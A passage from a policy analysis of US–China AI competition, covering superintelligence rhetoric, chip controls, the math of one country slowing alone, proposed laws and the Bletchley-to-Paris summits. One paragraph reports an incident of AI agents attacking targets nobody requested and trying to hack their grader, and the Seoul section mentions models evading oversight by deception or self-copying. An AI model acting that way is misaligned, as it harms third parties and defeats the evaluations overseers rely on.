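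Other officials still talk about superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that losing AI to China would be the end, because a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described Bessent's view to Thompson and added that nuclear security specialists find it hard to accept. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), regulators had 60 days to work out what the new term meant, so the change of name is poor evidence of a new goal. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that by 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump was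 promising "joint guardrails" with China.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected the phrase "arms race" even for military AI, where it should fit best. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that scholars reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. He still worried that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field unsafe systems.

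Later figures only partly support him. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That growth, about 31% a year, is fast enough for an arms race, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's whole request. Both figures predate the Action Plan's push for more military purchasing. They also leave out most of the AI that matters to defence ministries, because private companies pay to develop the models that are best at finding software flaws.

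### What Beijing wants from AI

China's government announced in 2017 a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main policy today is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes AI Plus as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries adopted without any one country winning.

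The Chinese government's actions fit this language. A state that wanted to reach superintelligence first would probably gather its scarce chips into one large project, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to do this. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

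Beijing does compete for influence over the rules and technology that other countries adopt. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for global technical standards and for AI to be safe and controllable. In September 2026, Xi invited the BRICS group of emerging economies to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization and proposed a shared community for open-source AI. InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on one by Bloomberg, interprets this as a bid to shape global standards. Washington has a similar aim. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai note that the United States plans to export a full package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

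China's security assessments of generative AI cover only the services that companies offer to the public, so a developer can train a more capable model for its own use without passing one. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Xi committed China to open-source AI in a speech in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing could catch a model with dangerous hacking abilities before its developer let anyone download it.

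Chinese officials have since become more openly worried about AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six major risks, beginning with the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Chen also called for a system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026). But much of the danger he described comes from China's enemies using AI, and that fear gives a government reason to catch up as well as to be careful. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow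 development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing rejected American calls to slow down at about the same time.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, came closer to the fears of American researchers when it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest such language to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. According to jacquesthibs, however, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

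On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that developers had already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

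The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. Scholars had already discussed possible limits on access to Chinese open-source models in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* in July. Such controls are evidence of rivalry but, like American chip controls, are not a slowdown.

### Money and chips

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. In 2025, private investment in AI was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. Chan cites an estimate that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, plans to invest more than $50 billion over several years. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion from private funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

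Thompson describes China as significantly behind in both compute and data-centre construction. China's strengths are in other areas. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, produces about half of the world's AI researchers, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

It is hard to tell from these figures what China would do if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to stake everything on ever more compute, because they have so few advanced chips. The summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on other kinds of progress both to such constraints and to Beijing's policy. To the extent that the constraints are responsible,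 China could speed up if it got more chips, even if its aims stayed the same. Its modest spending is therefore weak evidence that it would agree to hold back.

### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the claim that the United States and China are racing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI may at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China is not behaving as if it believed this.

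In their article for The Wire China, he and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. They conclude that the race to AGI is among American companies. An article in Transformer reaches much the same conclusion, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent confirmation. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI was under way.

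The main reply is that Chinese companies have announced that they aim to build AGI or superintelligence, goals that the government leaves out of its plans. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) noted that Alibaba's public commitment to both goals challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

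Thompson concludes that people are becoming less certain that China lacks interest in AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the Americans' work on keeping AI safe and under control.

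Chinese companies' goals may still differ from those of American companies. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than suddenly, through software that improves itself. *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, recommends a different route from building ever-larger data centres. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

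Alibaba can pursue AGI for the same commercial reasons as OpenAI, so its roadmap does not show that Beijing would resist a limit on superintelligence. State spending is a better sign of Beijing's intentions, and it is substantial. But the policies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe, such as making more compute and data available to large and small firms, would help a government pursue either AGI or widespread adoption of AI.

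The two states are competing over technology, markets and standards, but there is little evidence that China's leaders are racing for superintelligence. China may still refuse to stop, but its aims affect how much it would give up in an agreement. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals gives up less by accepting a limit on the most capable models than one that hopes to rule the world with them. Sheehan, who thinks Beijing treats AI as a tool for many industries, nevertheless told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real.

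### Race talk as a case against regulation

Companies and politicians use the race as an argument, whether or not China is racing. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it.

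Companies were citing competition with China before there was much of a race. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the government on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

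Companies with different interests have cited competition with China to recommend contradictory policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that America could win, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A self-serving argument can still be correct, but at least one of these companies had to be wrong about what the competition required. The argument has not always prevailed, since Congress did not enact the ban on state regulation. People who make it can also change their minds. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries, but in 2026, with China still competing, he called for slower development.

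Abiri finds a comparable pattern in Beijing. As early as 2018, Xi urged officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", so American companies did not invent all of the competitive language, though Xi was not talking about superintelligence. Abiri suggests that this rivalry helped soften China's 2023 rules on generative AI. He acknowledges that the evidence for this is weaker than for the United States, because Beijing makes policy in private. Reuters attributed the softer rules to Beijing's wish to support the industry, which a government might want to do for economic reasons alone.

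### How a mistaken belief could start a race

The belief that the United States and China are racing could come true even if it began as a mistake. American officials who believe that China is racing may speed up their own programmes, and the security dilemma may then lead China to do the same, which would seem to prove the Americans right. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race in this way even if it is not racing now. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays in which contributors argue that the belief's accuracy matters less than its power to fulfil itself.

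*Are you really in a race?* recounts how American scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, although Germany had decided against a comparable project in 1942. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because it believed it was behind the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union decided against a missile build-up of its own in 1958. In both cases, the main effect was that the United States accelerated a dangerous technology by itself. The Soviet Union later built both bombs and missiles in large numbers, however, so the United States did eventually face a real threat.

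There are signs of the same process in AI, mostly among people who might otherwise have favoured restraint. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting complain that the plan's first line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. However, American rhetoric may matter less to Beijing than what American models can do. Chen's essay on AI risks cited the hacking abilities of two models. If those abilities are driving China to compete, milder language from Washington would not be enough to stop it.

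Some Chinese researchers speak of an arms race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published in September 2026. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. He reasoned that even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies would still build the models that end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, referring here to a race between companies rather than countries.

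But Liu also gave a reason closer to national rivalry. He wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang, who finds the comparison abhorrent, thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system. She reports that Chinese technologists used to believe they shared their American colleagues' ideals, but that many are now concluding that hostility to China is the Americans' only motive.

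Liu is one researcher, and the people who praised his post online are not a representative sample of the industry, though several prominent outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. In the passages Zhang translates, Liu explains why he would not stop while others carried on, but he does not say what he would do if they stopped too.

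## The case for and against one country slowing alone

If the United States slowed its AI developers while China carried on, it would give up some of its lead. Opponents of slowing alone argue that a lead in AI is decisive, that the American lead is short, and that China would not slow down too. Amodei, who wants slower development, accepts much of this. According to Bauschard's summary of the September 2026 essay, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead.

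### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction, f, of normal, while the follower carries on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so the follower catches up after L ÷ (1 − f) months:

| Leader's speed | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half of normal | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
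| Three-quarters of normal | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the leader's total delay by the time the follower draws level always equals the original lead. A leader that is six months ahead and goes at half speed for 12 months makes six months of normal progress, so it ends up six months behind where it would have been. At three-quarters speed for 24 months, it makes 18 months of progress and is again six months behind.

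This is a problem for anyone who wants the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Even a nine-month lead is too short for that, and a government would probably want to keep some of its lead in reserve. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States probably cannot do this without an international agreement (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

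The calculation assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which is unlikely to be true of China. Besides distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, tilmanr and Schaeffer list several other American contributions to Chinese AI: Chinese developers buy simulated tasks used to train models, hire researchers who return from the United States, and use American models in their own work.

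Suppose that only a share, h, of the follower's progress is its own, and that the rest slows in proportion to the leader's. The gap then closes at h times the previous rate, and the delay the leader can gain rises from L to L ÷ h. If half of China's progress were its own, an American slowdown to half speed would slow China to three-quarters speed. A six-month lead would last 24 months instead of 12 and allow a year of delay. For the same lead to allow two years of delay, three-quarters of China's progress would have to come from the United States.

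Nobody has measured this share well, and it would change over time. Chinese developers might not slow down for some months, because they could keep distilling models that American companies had already released. As they caught up, they would have less left to copy, and they could not overtake American companies by copying alone. The simple formula is therefore probably too optimistic about the early months of a slowdown and too pessimistic about the later ones.

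### How far ahead the United States is

The most widely quoted measures of the American lead are percentages. ChinaTechNews, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), reports an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The gap narrowed after GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. Chinese models also took two places that month in the global ranking of LiveBench, a public set of tests for language models. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

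These figures aren't on the same scale as the fall from 9% to 2% that Abiri cites. His figures come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the gap was already 2% in early 2025, 6% in June 2026 can't be a record low by that measure. Both measures may be accurate, but Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, while the other appears to give more weight to difficult tasks.

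A percentage also can't go into the catch-up formula, which needs a lead in months. A model that scores 6% lower may be only weeks behind when the best models are improving quickly, or a year behind when they are improving slowly. The available estimates in months are Mozilla's four, for Chinese models that anyone can download, and the "up to nine" in Ahmed's headline. If the follower's speed doesn't change, the United States could therefore delay for between four and nine months.

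Both estimates may miss part of the lead, because companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. A government deciding how much to slow down would want to compare the best systems inside American and Chinese companies, but outsiders cannot test those systems. It would also need to know what the systems can do. Bauschard points out that one country may lead in cyberattacks while another leads in robotics or in getting AI into factories, and that no single ranking captures this.

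The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic estimates in a policy paper that chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to Tokenfeed, a small news site. Huawei could increase its output and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing so quickly. The comparison leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, so it understates the computing power they can use. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described China's chipmakers as "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

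Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising if China is years behind in chips. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes this to efficiency, saying that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the highest possible performance, while Chinese companies accept slightly lower performance to use much less computing power. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers copy American models. The more they rely on copying rather than on their own efficient methods, the more an American slowdown would slow them.

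### Whether chip controls lengthen the lead

The United States restricts chip sales to China partly to extend its lead. Developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so they should progress more slowly. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Another Anthropic paper describes the democracies' main task as to avoid "squandering our advantage".

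Effective controls would allow the United States to slow down for longer. If they cut China to 80% of its previous speed, American developers could also drop to 80% and keep their lead indefinitely. If they dropped to half speed, a six-month lead would last 20 months instead of 12, and they could delay development by ten months instead of six.

Washington's policy has not moved steadily in this direction. It allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, the company's second-tier AI chip and, according to Bessent, still the most advanced that China can buy under licence. Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese developers could previously avoid the controls by renting chips that never entered China to train their models. The effect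 on Chinese models will take months to appear, because developers need that long to train a model and prepare it for release.

The evidence from earlier controls is mixed. By Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, Chinese developers narrowed the gap between 2025 and mid-2026 while the United States was restricting their access to chips. The controls did not stop them from catching up, but without controls they might have caught up sooner, or moved ahead. Ahmed reports in late November that Chinese models may fall further behind, and names export controls, the state of China's own chip industry and a crackdown on distillation as causes, so if the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

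Bessent has said that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s because China is trying to build its own chip industry. If so, the chips Washington permits are doing little to speed China up, and the controls may be encouraging it to develop a supply that Washington can't cut off. This still helps the United States in the short term, because Chinese developers have to use worse chips. The long-term effect depends on how soon Huawei and other Chinese firms can catch up, which Bessent estimates would take many years. However, Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.

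### Whether the lead is decisive

A country that slowed down alone might lose its lead for a few months. The case against slowing depends on how much harm losing the lead would cause. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

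Bauschard, who doubts that models matter more than manufacturing or logistics, objects that this argument is missing steps. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If Chinese AI could attack American weapons systems without American AI detecting it, China would have a serious advantage, but only in that one ability, and it might last only until the next American model.

He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. That is not quite fair, because the quoted passage mentions loss of control first.

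In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning a race would give a country complete domination over the losers. They argue that racing would make nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less effective, and that countries could get most of the benefits by cooperating. But this is an argument against speeding up, and someone could accept it all and still think that the United States should keep its present pace until China agrees to slow down.

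Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the belief that cutting safety rules makes a country safer, and disputes each of them:

- *Extra speed produces a durable lead.* Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months.
- *Regulation holds innovation back.* Abiri replies that good rules often help companies, and gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
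- *Deregulation improves national security overall.* Abiri replies that it exposes the country to cyberattacks and misinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

Defenders of speed can answer the first objection with the dominance doctrine's prediction that leads will last once AI automates AI research. A country that slowed down just before then might never catch up. But the objection weakens the everyday version of the argument, in which any loss of ground to China is a disaster, because if followers catch up in months, a country that falls behind can catch up too.

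The second objection doesn't apply to a slowdown, which holds development back by definition. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, so the evidence is indirect even for milder AI rules. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

The third depends on whether the greater threat is a country's own AI or its rival's. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A lead helps defenders if they find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. It gives much less protection against the small groups that Abiri worries about, which could use American models to make biological weapons. The United States could be years ahead of China and still face that danger,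 unless it had rules on how developers test their models and how laboratories screen orders for DNA.

Some opponents of a slowdown think countries are competing for more than military superiority. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can also win by creating the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on which everyone else builds. He writes that China already leads here, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. He thinks Amodei's plan would make things worse, because inspectors and a power of recall don't suit models that anyone can copy. This is a good objection to controls on releasing open models, but a weaker one to a limit on the most advanced research, because an American company could still release open versions of existing models.

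### What a country might gain by slowing alone

A country that slows its own developers may have fewer accidents. Amodei's September essay cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The country with the most capable models is likely to face such dangers first, so it has a reason to be cautious even if no other country is.

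But if Chinese developers built equally capable agents a few months later and took fewer precautions, the American slowdown would only have postponed the accident. The slowdown would do more good if American researchers used the time to develop safety methods that others could copy. Chorzempa's impression that Chinese companies expect to borrow American safety work is encouraging, though it comes from only one analyst.

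Slowing down can also protect a country's lead. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, immediately gets the leader's latest work, no matter how fast the leader was moving. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the new model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Suppose a country is six months ahead and could make theft impossible by giving up two of those months. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the delay preserves more of it on average when the chance of theft without the delay is above one in three.

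Less American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. The blog post *America First*, by mtslive, speculates that if American companies agreed to slow down, open models in the rest of the world would probably slow too, and the American lead might survive. The post draws on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what lay behind a new model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. It also suggests that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That option makes copying a weaker reason for a slowdown, because a government that only wanted to stop copying could choose secrecy and let development continue. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to concentrate on distillation because it probably has a large effect and would be relatively easy to reduce.

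Finally, a country might slow down to persuade others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes this working between companies. He asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and he says those companies then took more interest in the practices. Governments don't compete for staff like this, so an American slowdown would have to influence Beijing in some other way.

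Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This makes sense if the two countries are in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the pause to catch up. Each month of pause would also shorten the American lead by a month, so with a six-month lead, American negotiators would have less than half a year to find out which game they were in.

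Restraint is harder to read as a friendly signal when it comes with chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. Singer says China rejected the essay partly because it fiercely opposes American containment of its economy. Chip controls let the United States slow down for longer without losing its lead, but they also make China less likely to follow.

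### Laws that slow AI, or could

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating AI, but its AI Act of 2024 does not limit how capable a model may become. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. This work may delay a model, but a developer that does it can train a stronger one at any time.

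In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's other requirements by up to 16 months. These cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, not the development of frontier models. The Commission was worried about costs to business, and the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal is poor evidence that Europe gave up a slowdown because of a race. Abiri cites an earlier Commission plan, from April 2025, that set the goal of becoming "a global leader" in AI and stressed competitiveness. Both documents suggest that economic competition has influenced European policy, but a government can worry about competitiveness without fearing a military rival.

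In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how directly they could slow development:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
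- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. By itself, this would not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

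The SAFE AI Act's limit would be a slowdown in the full sense, and the draft would apply it whether or not China slowed down too. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. That is at least twice as long as the estimated American lead, and longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions have grown since then and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. If a new majority passed a law like the SAFE AI Act while competition with China continued, the strong claim that rivalry makes slowing impossible would be false.

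Amodei's November essay proposes a different kind of legal speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI from building its own successors with no human involvement. During the wait, the company could keep training models without using the new one.

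Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. His group estimates that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right and China kept its speed, a six-month lead would be enough for the United States to adopt the waiting period alone and still reach both milestones first. With a four-month lead, it might reach the second after China.

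## What governments agreed at the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris

A government that thinks slowing AI alone is too risky could still agree with its rivals to slow down together. Governments had three early chances to do this at the AI summits in Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but their refusal could prove that rivalry prevents restraint only if signing would have restrained them.

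### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that people might fail to control.

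The governments did not agree to limit the development of such models. They promised to study the risks together and to base policies on those risks, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which left each government to decide how cautious to be.

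On the second day, the United States, nine other countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss cooperation on testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined in describing the danger but was not part of this smaller group. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration the following May, so China's absence from the Seoul texts continued a division that had begun at Bletchley.

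The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments adopted in Seoul. In two of them, the leaders of a smaller group of governments supported creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers, and proposed an international network to link them. South Korea promised to set up its own institute, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. Companies made separate voluntary promises.

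Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the third text, again without China. It described the risks that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* called these thresholds red lines.

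Neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced a limit on AI development. The kind of threshold that ministers described at Seoul is closer to one than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but they defined it as the point at which a model would be too risky without safeguards, so a developer could go past it by adding safeguards. They did not decide what would happen to a developer that added none. They also recognised a duty to manage the risks only of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

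### How the Paris summit differed

France and India co-chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. They used "action" mainly to mean adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. The British organisers had limited their summit to 100 people representing 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, which made agreement harder but helped France attract investors.

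The agenda was also broader. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Only the last two left obvious room for the dangers discussed at Bletchley. The organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they wanted to "demystify" AI in "a shift from science fiction to reality", and promised to show 50 projects that served the public interest.

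The French government also had industrial aims. A background note from the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, discussed how Europe could attract investment and produce "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions". President Emmanuel Macron announced that France had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the next few years. He also used the phrase "plug baby, plug!", a play on Trump's slogan about drilling for oil, to advertise French nuclear power to companies that needed electricity for data centres.

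Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and she said the Commission's new InvestAI programme would add €50 billion. So the French and European leaders best placed to put restraint on the agenda were using the summit to speed up their own AI industries.

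### What the statement contains

The 60 or so governments and international bodies that signed the final text set out six priorities: widening access to AI, making it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", encouraging innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market, improving AI's effects on work, making it environmentally sustainable, and strengthening international cooperation on governance. The practical measures were modest. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

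The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or frontier models. It uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to address the threat to "information integrity" from problems such as misinformation. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but made no new commitments on the safety of the most capable models.

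The Paris statement also omits the thresholds planned in Seoul. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had planned them, 21 signed the statement. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to define red lines for AI in Paris, but the Paris summit "went the other way".

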